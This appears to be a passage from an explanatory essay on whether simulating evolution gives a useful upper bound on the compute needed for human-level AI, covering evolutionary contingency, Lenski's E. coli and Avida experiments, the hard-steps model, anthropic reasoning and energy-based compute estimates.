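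Only the luck evolution needed in the 600 million years since the first neurons matters here. The anchor starts at that point, so an engineer doesn't have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells, however improbable those were.

### Gould and Conway Morris

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case that humans evolved by luck. The book is about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 500 million years old that contains many animals unlike anything alive today. Gould thought that an observer at the time could not have predicted which of them would leave descendants. He imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again."

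Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould never formally defined contingency and described his thought experiment in two ways. In one version, the replay starts from exactly the same state, and only chance events such as mutations can make it turn out differently. In the other, someone changes a small detail at the start. An engineer's simulation of evolution would differ from the original in both respects, because nobody can reconstruct the ocean of 600 million years ago in detail and the simulated mutations would be new.

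In the book, Gould had praised the Burgess Shale work of the British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who came to the opposite conclusion. Conway Morris emphasises convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits. One of his examples in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) is the flagellum, a tail that microbes spin with a rotary motor. It evolved separately in bacteria and archaea, two very different groups of single-celled organisms. Eyes that form images may have evolved about forty times. The biologist Ernst Mayr, who debated the odds of intelligent aliens with Carl Sagan, therefore thought eyes were not improbable at all, though he was much more doubtful about intelligence.

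Both men could be right about what they studied, because *Homo sapiens* is a much more specific outcome than intelligence. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out, woodpeckers with their beaks and the aye-aye with a long, thin finger. Someone could have correctly predicted that an animal in Madagascar would eat those grubs but wrongly predicted that it would have a beak. Someone forecasting AI needs to predict only the ability, since an AI can be as intelligent as a human without resembling one.

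### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Gould regretted that nobody could perform his experiment, but biologists have done so on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain. Blount explains in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011) that the purpose was to test the role of historical contingency. Every day, the team moves a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where it goes through six or seven generations before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the team freezes a sample that it can later revive.

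The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. All twelve populations got better at growing on glucose, but for more than 30,000 generations none could use the citrate, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. One population had gained the ability to use it by generation 31,500.

Citrate use may have required a single extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any of the populations at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only because of earlier ones in the population that evolved it. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by reviving frozen cells from different points in that population's history and letting them evolve again, in three experiments with 72, 340 and 2,800 populations. Seventeen populations evolved citrate use, all from cells frozen at generation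 20,000 or later. They also found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. So by generation 20,000 the original population had probably acquired a mutation that made citrate use more likely to evolve.

Such dependence on history requires epistasis, the interaction between genes that also creates fitness valleys. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* notes that if mutations affected fitness independently, their order would not matter. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) adds that timing also mattered, because the population had to keep its potential to benefit from citrate until competition from other useful mutations had declined.

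The flasks illustrate the problem with the anchor on a small scale. Citrate use evolved in one population after about 31,500 generations, but the other eleven still lacked it after 65,000. All twelve together therefore went through roughly 750,000 generations for one success, about 24 times as many as someone who saw only the successful flask would estimate. We similarly can observe only one history of life on Earth, and it is one in which human-level intelligence evolved.

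Lenski told The Scientist's *Evolution loves history* in 2008 that the replays were perhaps the clearest demonstration yet of historical contingency. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute how much the long wait for citrate use shows. In 2016 they and Dustin Van Hofwegen had grown *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favoured any cell able to use citrate, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within as few as 12 generations. Further mutations that improved the ability appeared within 100 generations. This doesn't contradict the 2008 replays, which tested what happens in Lenski's flasks. But it is more encouraging for engineers, because it shows that a trait that depends on luck under one form of selection can evolve routinely under another.

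Chance can also eliminate a successful type. After the citrate users appeared, a second type of cell that couldn't use citrate lived alongside them for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) expected that the citrate users had outcompeted it. They restarted the population twenty times from each of two samples frozen before the extinction, and the second type survived every time. They concluded that an unnoticed disturbance in the laboratory had probably killed it.

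Blount and colleagues find that, across many experiments of this kind, populations starting from the same ancestor usually reach similar fitness, often by changing the same genes, though less often by the same mutations. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that evolution can be both repeatable and contingent, because separate populations can acquire the same mutations even when many of these help only after earlier ones. Outcomes differ more when the starting populations separated longer ago. This is a reason for caution about whether human-level intelligence would evolve again, because a rerun from the first nervous systems would have 600 million years to diverge.

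### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Clever animals only distantly related to us are better evidence about whether human-level intelligence would evolve again than anything in our own ancestry. We were bound to find every step that intelligence requires in our own lineage, however unlikely those steps were, but we might have found no intelligence in others.

Shulman and Bostrom describe three examples. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Our line separated from the crows' about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years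 ago, use tools, have some sense of number and may be about as intelligent as non-human great apes.

Biologists have begun to check whether such abilities come from separately evolved brain circuits. Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 compared the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex, across birds, mammals and in some cases reptiles. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they see and hear, but that the neurons in them form in different places and at different times in the embryo, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. The other two papers, led by Bastienne Zaremba and Nikolai Hecker, found that many inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of others, have changed much less since the common ancestor. So even if the circuits evolved separately, they did so partly from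 the same inherited components.

This counts strongly against the idea that the step from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain needed an extraordinary accident, but it doesn't rule out an accident in the common ancestor. Human, octopus and fly eyes have very different structures, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, both inherited from their common ancestor. Some less obvious feature of the first neurons may similarly have made large brains possible, and neurons themselves could have been very hard to evolve.

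Nor does any of these animals approach human abilities in mathematics or engineering. In slides for a talk on the subject, Shulman lists three possible explanations for finding octopuses, crows and elephants but no second species like us:

- human-level intelligence also evolves fairly easily;
- getting from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to a human is itself very improbable;
- or the common ancestor had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, and we see its descendants because we are among them.

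A crow's way of solving problems may also not scale up to human-level intelligence. Chess programs beat every human player, but adding more of the same code to the older ones would not have enabled them to do science. Having more neurons is not enough either. An African elephant has about three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours.

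The absence of a second technological species is weaker evidence than it appears that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans have spread everywhere and driven many large animals extinct, so another species would have had little chance to follow. Even if human-level intelligence were easy to evolve, the first species to reach it would usually find no others that had.

### Hard steps

The timing of human evolution is also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans took a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. Current estimates are that humans took about 4.5 billion years to appear and that the planet will become too hot for most life in roughly another billion. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of the Sun. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet.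 If it usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable, it seldom evolves, but where it does, it must appear while the planet is still habitable, and often late in that period. Carter preferred the second explanation.

In his model, evolution has to pass through certain steps in order, each with a constant chance of happening per year. A hard step is one whose average waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. If the planet is habitable for a time T and there are n hard steps with average waits a₁ to aₙ, the chance of completing them all is about

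p ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

If a planet is habitable for 5 billion years and evolution there must complete two steps, one with an average wait of 100 billion years and the other of 10,000 billion, only about one such planet in 80,000 will complete both. On those planets, each step takes 1.7 billion years on average, with 1.7 billion left over. Because both steps had to fit within the habitable period, the second looks no harder than the first, although it is a hundred times harder. We therefore can't work out how improbable a step was from how long it took on Earth.

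The habitable time Earth has left limits how many hard steps there were. If Earth has used about four fifths of its habitable time, the chance of completing n hard steps at least this early is 0.8ⁿ.

| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing with at least a fifth of the time left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Human evolution could have depended on a few enormous strokes of luck, but not hundreds. This matters for the anchor because it means the small improvements in our ancestors' brains were probably not all flukes.

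Shulman and Bostrom note an exception. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most early designs can't be extended to human-level intelligence, and whichever appears first prevents the others from evolving. Most planets would then be stuck with a poor design. The few lucky ones would develop at a normal pace, so their history would contain no sign of the luck. An engineer who reran evolution from before the first neurons could get stuck in the same way, but could start again.

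### Was the last step a hard one?

The change from ape to human took less than ten million years. Ege Erdil argues in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that this is too fast for a hard step, since hard steps on a successful planet should take hundreds of millions of years each. If everything important about general intelligence evolved during the change from ape to human, luck is not a problem for the evolution anchor.

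This is good evidence but not proof, because an improbable event can happen early. On planets where a hard step happens, it is about equally likely to come at any point in the available period. Suppose the step required an ape's brain, and apes had had such brains for ten million years when it happened, with another 1.1 billion years still available. The chance of it coming that early is about 1%. If the step could have happened in any mammal over the last 200 million years, the chance that it would have happened by now is about 15%, and the timing is no longer surprising. Shulman and Bostrom therefore say the model allows at most one hard step since our line split from the chimpanzees', whereas Erdil allows none.

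Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose that the two hardest steps in the history of life were the genetic code and symbolic language. Each needed a code, something to interpret it, and feedback that kept the two working together. None of these is much use without the others. A word, for instance, is useless until somebody else understands it. They suggest that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a transition, and that populations outside that range settle into a stable state without a code. This is a conjecture, and they don't estimate the probability of either step.

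*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, goes further and argues that designing general intelligence may be computationally intractable, in which case evolution produced it only by astronomical luck. The post divides the mind into an easy part, which selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which appeared by accident in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. In this account, selection then quickly adapted the easy part to the hard part, which would explain the rapid change that followed. The argument for intractability is a loose analogy with problems that computer scientists believe are hard. But if it were right, no realistic amount of computation would be enough to repeat what evolution did.

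In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) doubt that the last step, to human-level intelligence, was so special. Tool use, problem solving, social learning and communication all occur in other animals, and anthropologists have struggled to find any ability behind human technology that other animals lack entirely. Differences of degree could still be very hard to evolve, but a gradual path seems more likely when many species are already partway along it.

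### Rare accidents or slow oxygen?

The same paper challenges the whole hard-steps model. The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and on average they are about 840 million years apart, roughly as evenly spaced as Carter's model predicts. Mills and colleagues accept that this fits the model, but they have other explanations for the single origins and the even spacing.

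An event that happened several times can look unique if the other lineages died out. The ancestors of plants acquired chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis, by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago, though biologists long regarded the first event as unique. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out. The first lineage to evolve something may also prevent others from doing so, by occupying the available habitat or changing the planet. For example, life could hardly start again today, because the oxygen that living things release would destroy its early ingredients.

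The timing of human evolution may have depended on atmospheric oxygen. Based on the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere long term, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. Fire needs about 88% of today's level. If oxygen could only build up slowly, humans could not have appeared much earlier, even if every biological step was easy.

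Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Michael Bonsall made the best statistical case for hard steps in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). They started with very broad assumptions about how long each transition should take and updated them using the dates of the transitions on Earth. They concluded that the expected waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They also listed what could overturn this result, including an alternative explanation for why the transitions took hundreds of millions of years. Mills and colleagues offer such an explanation but do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

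The estimated chance that a transition was a hard step depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the transition gives equal probability to each order of magnitude of waiting time between 10^6 and 10^15 years. The Earth's history makes waits much below 10^8 years unlikely, but is no help in distinguishing a wait of 10^11 years from one of 10^15. Five of the seven remaining orders of magnitude are longer than 10^10 years, so the chance of a hard step is about 70%. If the original range had extended to 10^30 years, the chance would be about 90% on the same evidence. A biologist might reasonably object that nobody should give so much weight to enormous waiting times without a mechanism that would cause them.

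If Mills and colleagues are right, the upper bound is more likely to hold, and the estimate should fall a little, because some of the computation in the total took place while low oxygen was delaying the evolution of animals. Their account also requires the changes in the planet to have been likely. They acknowledge that if the rise of oxygen was a fluke, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. That would matter to someone looking for aliens but not to an engineer, who could set the oxygen level in a simulation as high as necessary.

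### Reasoning from our own existence

Carter's argument depends on an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one in which it evolves on only one in 10^1000 such planets. In both, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Whether our existence is still evidence for the first universe depends on an unresolved question in probability theory.

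Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people are created, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of these rooms and then learn that its number is 10 or lower. How likely is heads?

According to the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers who exist, called the reference class. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone wakes up in a room either way. If you then learn that your number is low, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people do if it landed tails.

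Those who also accept the *self-indication assumption*, or SIA, think your existence is evidence that there are many observers. They start by considering tails 100 times as likely as heads, since it creates 100 times as many people. Learning the room number then cancels this factor of 100, leaving them at even odds.

The two rules can give extremely different answers about evolution. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent species, SSA implies that our existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because every member of the class has the same experience. Under SIA, a world in which intelligence is common becomes up to 10^1000 times as probable, because it contains that many more observers like us. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh such a factor.

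Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) and gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that there are, which is a good reason to be suspicious of SIA. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) has difficulties too, because its answers depend on the reference class of observers, and there is no agreed way to choose one. SIA also doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. We evolved late in our planet's life and see no aliens, which would be strange if intelligence appeared quickly everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that even with SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

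Biological evidence matters more under SSA. If we thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding bats would make the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first, because we would exist with or without bats. The same reasoning applies to octopuses and crows, but not to our own ancestors, and it doesn't show how hard the gap between a crow and a human is to cross. Overall, Shulman and Bostrom think SIA strongly supports the assumption that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while SSA gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support.

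### How many Earths would an engineer need?

The obvious way to correct for luck is to divide the compute by the probability that a planet evolves human-level intelligence. But in an infinite universe that probability could be arbitrarily small, which would make the upper bound too large to be useful. Erdil rejects SIA, so he needs another way to limit the correction.

Erdil gets a limit from a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates how rare expanding civilisations must be to explain why we see none. In Erdil's version, about one planet in 10^20 produces one. Running 10^20 copies of the Earth would raise the compute required from 10^41 to 10^61 FLOP. But the AI researcher John Schulman pointed out that a large number of separate computations is far less useful than one that runs that many times as long.

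Suppose intelligence requires two hard steps in sequence, each taking 100 Earth lifetimes on average. The chance that a planet completes both within one lifetime is about 1 in 20,000, so an engineer would need about 20,000 separate planets to expect one success. A single planet that stayed habitable indefinitely would take about 200 lifetimes, because the first step would persist until the second occurred. With n hard steps, the chance of success grows as Tⁿ while the run length T is short compared with the average time per step. If the success rate in one Earth lifetime is one in 10^20, a single run would therefore need to be roughly 10^(20/n) times as long to succeed.

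| Number of hard steps | Increase in compute | 10^41 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 3 | 5 million | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |
| 12 | 50 | 5 × 10^42 |

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson considers 3 to 12 hard steps plausible, and that Erdil concludes the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude. The correction could be zero if Erdil is right about the last ten million years.

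The correction could be larger than six orders of magnitude, though. The formula assumes that all the steps are equally hard, which gives the smallest correction for a given success rate. With three steps, two might take ten Earth lifetimes each and the third 10^18. The success rate would still be about one in 10^20, but the run would have to be 10^18 times as long instead of five million times. Carter's model implies that the Earth's history would look the same in both cases. However, the one-in-10^20 figure covers everything from the origin of life onwards. If the hardest steps came before the first neurons, an engineer would not have to repeat them.

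An engineer could replace one long run with many shorter ones by saving the simulated world after each hard step and starting every later run from there, but only if the engineer recognised the step when it happened. In Lenski's experiment, the change that made citrate use possible went unnoticed for more than 10,000 generations. The team found roughly when it had occurred only by working backwards after the bacteria had begun using citrate.

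Biologists can reduce some of this uncertainty. They can date the rise of oxygen more precisely, look for signs that supposedly unique events happened more than once, and find out how similar the brains of crows and octopuses are to ours. The most useful discovery for the anchor would be how language and abstract reasoning evolved. If they developed through many small changes that were each useful, the most plausible hard step since the first neurons would turn out not to have been hard, and a forecaster would have little reason to raise the estimate above 10^41 FLOP. If they required several improbable changes at once, biologists might be able to estimate how improbable. But biological discoveries can't settle whether to accept SIA, or how much prior probability a forecaster should give to extremely long waits.

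## What would a rerun of evolution have to simulate?

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only the activity of neurons. In nature, those neurons were in bodies that swam, ate and fled, and nobody had to compute their surroundings. An engineer rerunning evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the water, food and predators in every run.

Sempere uses AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, to illustrate the problem. Running it takes one computation to choose the moves and another to keep track of the board. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so a program can't work out how they fire without also simulating the animal's surroundings. Keeping track of a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a planet might take a great deal. Jennifer Lin adds that a brain affects its surroundings only through a body, so a rerun would also have to simulate eyes,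 muscles and whatever else connects the brain to its surroundings.

### How detailed a world?

Cotra expected simulating the environment to take less computation than simulating the brains. The programs that played video games in 2020 used about as much computation as the games themselves, and she thought larger networks could still improve at the same games. She also thought some abstract mathematical environments might take very little computation and still be rich enough to train an intelligent agent. But she was writing about AI training in general. A literal rerun of evolution can't replace the ocean with an abstract mathematical environment, so her reasons are weaker for this anchor.

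Sempere's examples of simulated environments range from the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to an Earth-sized planet with an atmosphere as detailed as those in weather forecasting models. He mentions one forecasting supercomputer that performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running these machines for the 10^16 seconds of animal evolution would take 5 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^32 FLOP, respectively. Even the larger figure is less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's total, so adding either would barely change the anchor.

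Ahuja and Schmidt also cite a global atmospheric model run on the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, which needed about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per simulated day. That is 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, about the same as Minecraft needs. But the model divided the air into columns about ten kilometres wide, which is too coarse to give a wolf and the deer it is chasing different positions.

The computation needed rises quickly with more detail. Making the columns ten times narrower requires a hundred times as many of them and time steps a tenth as long, or about a thousand times the computation. Columns one metre wide would need 5 × 10^23 FLOP per simulated second, only a twentieth of what Cotra allows for all the neurons. Also using ten thousand times as many vertical layers would bring the figure to 5 × 10^27, or 500 times the computation for the brains. Misha Yagudin gave Sempere a scale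 for judging such results. An environment that adds 10% makes no difference, one that needs ten times as much computation as the brains means Cotra made a mistake, and one that needs 10^10 times as much is "a disaster".

One reader who replied to Sempere asked instead how good a world engineers could simulate with relatively little extra compute. If the neurons need 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, another 4 × 10^24 for their surroundings would raise the total by only 40%. The Earth has about 5 × 10^14 square metres of surface, so each 10-metre square would get nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly the power of a high-end graphics card.

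The reader also tried dividing the computation among animals instead of land. Ten billion human-sized creatures could have about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, enough to render a nearly photorealistic world for each one. Cotra's 10^21 worms would get only 4,000 FLOP/s each. Giving each worm 10^11 FLOP/s, the equivalent of a modest graphics card, would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP. The reader doubted that the worms mattered so much. A nematode has no eyes, so a few numbers for temperature, touch and nearby chemicals could be enough to simulate its surroundings.

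Sempere was only partly persuaded. Animals and objects move from one square to the next, so the squares can't be independent. A program could save computation by simulating only the places where animals are, but it would have to store the other places and keep them consistent. Another reader pointed out that Cotra's forecast assumes AI algorithms will become more efficient, and that software for simulating environments may not improve as fast. The first reader eventually agreed that simulating the environment might raise the anchor by six orders of magnitude, but thought this would hardly matter to anyone who treated the anchor as a loose upper bound.

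Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. They considered including only as much detail as human senses can detect, but this would leave out microbes, which have greatly influenced human evolution even though people can't see them. A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and fewer animals, and so fewer mutations. They gave up partly because they realized that any answer would be a guess about what evolution might have needed. The anchor had been attractive because it relied on what evolution had actually used, and so seemed to avoid such guesses.

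### Totals from atoms and energy

Other critics have replaced Cotra's calculation altogether. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that neurons have no "privileged position" in evolution, since a heart or a change in the weather can affect which DNA survives just as a brain can. The blogger therefore proposes simulating everything down to molecules:

10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment = 10^44 atoms.

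At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP. The post gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 FLOP, but Ahuja and Schmidt correct the total to 10^60.

Even the corrected figure is much too low for a molecular simulation. The oceans alone contain about 10^47 atoms, and animals lived only in the sea for more than 100 million years. One operation per second is also far too few, because molecular simulations advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds and need at least a hundred operations per atom at each step. A drop of water contains about 5 × 10^21 atoms, so simulating it for one second would take 5 × 10^38 FLOP, and simulating it for two hundred seconds would take as much computation as the entire evolution anchor. The anchor would be useless as an upper bound if a rerun needed this level of detail, but nobody has given a reason to think that intelligence depends on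 the position of every water molecule. The blogger doesn't expect engineers to run into this limit, since they can learn from existing brains.

Ege Erdil's 10^45 FLOP comes from physics. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat,

E = k × T × ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. As Ahuja and Schmidt report it, the calculation goes like this:

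1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
2. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of outer space, erasing a bit takes 3 × 10^-23 joules. The budget therefore allows about 10^47 erasures a year.
3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins, which removes two orders of magnitude.
4. Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three more.
5. Real physical systems use far more energy than the minimum, which removes four or five.
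6. Most of the energy plays no part in evolution, which removes two or three.

Together, the reductions remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, leaving 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil's figure is 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The fourth step may remove too much. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* estimates about ten erasures per FLOP for the low-precision numbers common in AI, which would raise Erdil's total by one or two orders of magnitude. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil accepts that the limit is very loose, but says a loose limit is easier to justify for a process that nobody understands well.

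Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this upper limit. The average joule of sunlight surely does less computation than a joule of human food, so they replaced Landauer's minimum with the energy that people use per FLOP. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, gives an upper limit of 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on the energy used by the whole body and 6 × 10^40 FLOP based on the brain alone, both slightly below Cotra's total.

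The method as they describe it gives much larger numbers. According to Macmillan's *Energy needs and expenditures can be measured*, an average man uses about 82 watts. If his brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, as Cotra assumes, he gets about 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and a billion years of the Earth's energy at that rate comes to 5 × 10^46 FLOP. Counting only the brain's energy, about a fifth of the body's, raises that total to about 2 × 10^47. Their published limits are about three million times lower, and the text of their report doesn't explain the difference.

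A reduction of about that size would be reasonable. Plants capture roughly a thousandth of the sunlight, animals use perhaps a few per cent of what plants capture, and nervous systems use a few per cent of that, so nervous systems use about a millionth of the sunlight. But a figure based on these guesses is no longer a firm physical limit. Ahuja and Schmidt posted their report as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked. Their headline figures are upper limits, and their best guesses are much lower, at 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37 FLOP.

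The physicist Philip Kurian reached another very large total, though he wasn't trying to forecast AI. His 2025 paper, *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, bases its estimate on protein fibres in cells that can share a single photon among many molecules. It puts their maximum speed at 10^13 operations per second, assumes 100 fibres in each complex cell, and concludes that such cells have performed at most 10^60 operations in the Earth's history, although its inputs give a figure nearer 10^59. This total is a limit on what the fibres could do, and doesn't show that cells use them to compute anything. Its match with the 10^60 from the atom count is a coincidence.

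Kurian estimates that simulating animal neurons alone would take about 10^25 operations per second, the same as Cotra's estimate. The agreement is again weak corroboration, because Kurian assumes about 2 × 10^22 neurons at 1,000 operations per second each, while Shulman and Bostrom counted about 500 times as many neurons.

| Source | Total (FLOP) | What the total measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 | A limit on the computation evolution did, based on human energy use |
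| Cotra | 10^41 | The cost of simulating all animal neurons, without bodies or surroundings |
| Erdil | 10^45 | A limit on the computation evolution did, based on the Earth's energy |
| Kurian | 10^60 | A limit on what protein fibres in cells could have done |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | 10^60 | The cost of simulating life and its surroundings atom by atom |

The energy totals can't resolve Sempere's objection, because simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself. A falling drop of water uses almost no energy, but no computer on Earth could simulate all its molecules for a second. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge this, and note that critics of the anchor seldom distinguish between what evolution did and what simulating it would require. Using the anchor as an upper bound requires an estimate of what the simulation would take, which depends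 on a level of detail that nobody knows how to choose.

### Evolution inside computers

Experiments in digital evolution show how much an organism's surroundings matter, at least for very simple organisms. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer, and seeded its memory with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Copying errors acted as mutations, and the system deleted old and faulty programs to make room. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon evolved. They had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Some of the neighbours then evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to exploit the parasites. Ray had not written any of these strategies into the system.

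In Tierra, programs could improve only by getting better at copying themselves and at exploiting or resisting others. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created a similar system called Avida in 1993 and let programs get extra processor time by doing calculations. Ofria and Adami later used Avida with Richard Lenski, who runs the long experiment on *E. coli*, to study how a complex ability evolves.

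In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but not calculate. The calculation with the largest reward, EQU, compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and marks every position where they match. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU requires at least five NANDs, correctly combined with instructions for moving data. Eight simpler calculations also earned rewards, and the reward doubled with each additional NAND a calculation required.

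EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The first programs to perform it used a median of 28 instructions for the task, and removing any one of those destroyed the ability. Even so, each program differed by only one or two mutations from a parent that couldn't perform EQU, because most of the necessary instructions had already evolved for simpler calculations. In three populations, EQU depended on the mutation just before it, which had been harmful when it appeared. One of these mutations had cut fitness by more than half.

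The team then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it. These populations tested more genotypes on average than the earlier ones (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million) because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. But no single simpler calculation was essential. When the team stopped rewarding one or two of the eight, in every possible combination, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

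This is the best experimental evidence that matching evolution's computation is not enough. Each population executed about 10^10 instructions, and whether it evolved EQU depended on which abilities its surroundings rewarded. More computation might have made up for missing rewards, but the amount needed could have been enormous. Lenski and colleagues calculated that as few as 16 mutations could turn the ancestor into a program that performs EQU. With 26 possible instructions at each position, a blind search for one particular set of 16 would take about 4 × 10^22 attempts, or about 2 × 10^15 times the number of genotypes a population tested. Many other programs also perform EQU, so a blind search for any of them would take fewer attempts.

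The researchers anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps and that their experiment confirmed this. That is a good answer for biology, but an engineer trying to evolve human-level intelligence doesn't know which steps to reward.

Other organisms can supply some of those rewards. Big Biology's *Cognitive plasticity* quotes Richard Lewontin's 1970 remark that the environment and its organisms "actively codetermine each other". *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* added parasites to Avida that infected a host by performing one of the calculations the host used to collect resources, and then took some of its processor time. A host could escape by evolving a different calculation, and hosts with parasites evolved more complex ones.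 Interactions like these add little to what an engineer must simulate, because the organisms are already included. An environment made of living things also can't be recorded once and replayed, because it responds to what each organism does.

Digital organisms have evolved behaviour as well as logic. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior in Digital Organisms* describes programs in Avida that evolved a way to measure how far they had travelled. But nothing in such systems has approached the intelligence of an insect, and the systems tend to stop producing anything new. In the late 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed statistics for how fast useful novelties accumulate. Their measures kept growing for the fossil record but levelled off for the artificial systems they tested. Ray later ran Tierra on a network of computers, hoping for a digital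 version of the Cambrian explosion, but it did not happen.

The lineage that Lenski and colleagues followed in most detail could perform all nine calculations its environment rewarded by the 306th of the 344 genetic changes in its history. After that, it could gain only by reproducing more efficiently, because the environment had no further problems to solve. This may be a limit of small simulated worlds rather than of evolution in computers, but nobody has built a world rich enough to test that.

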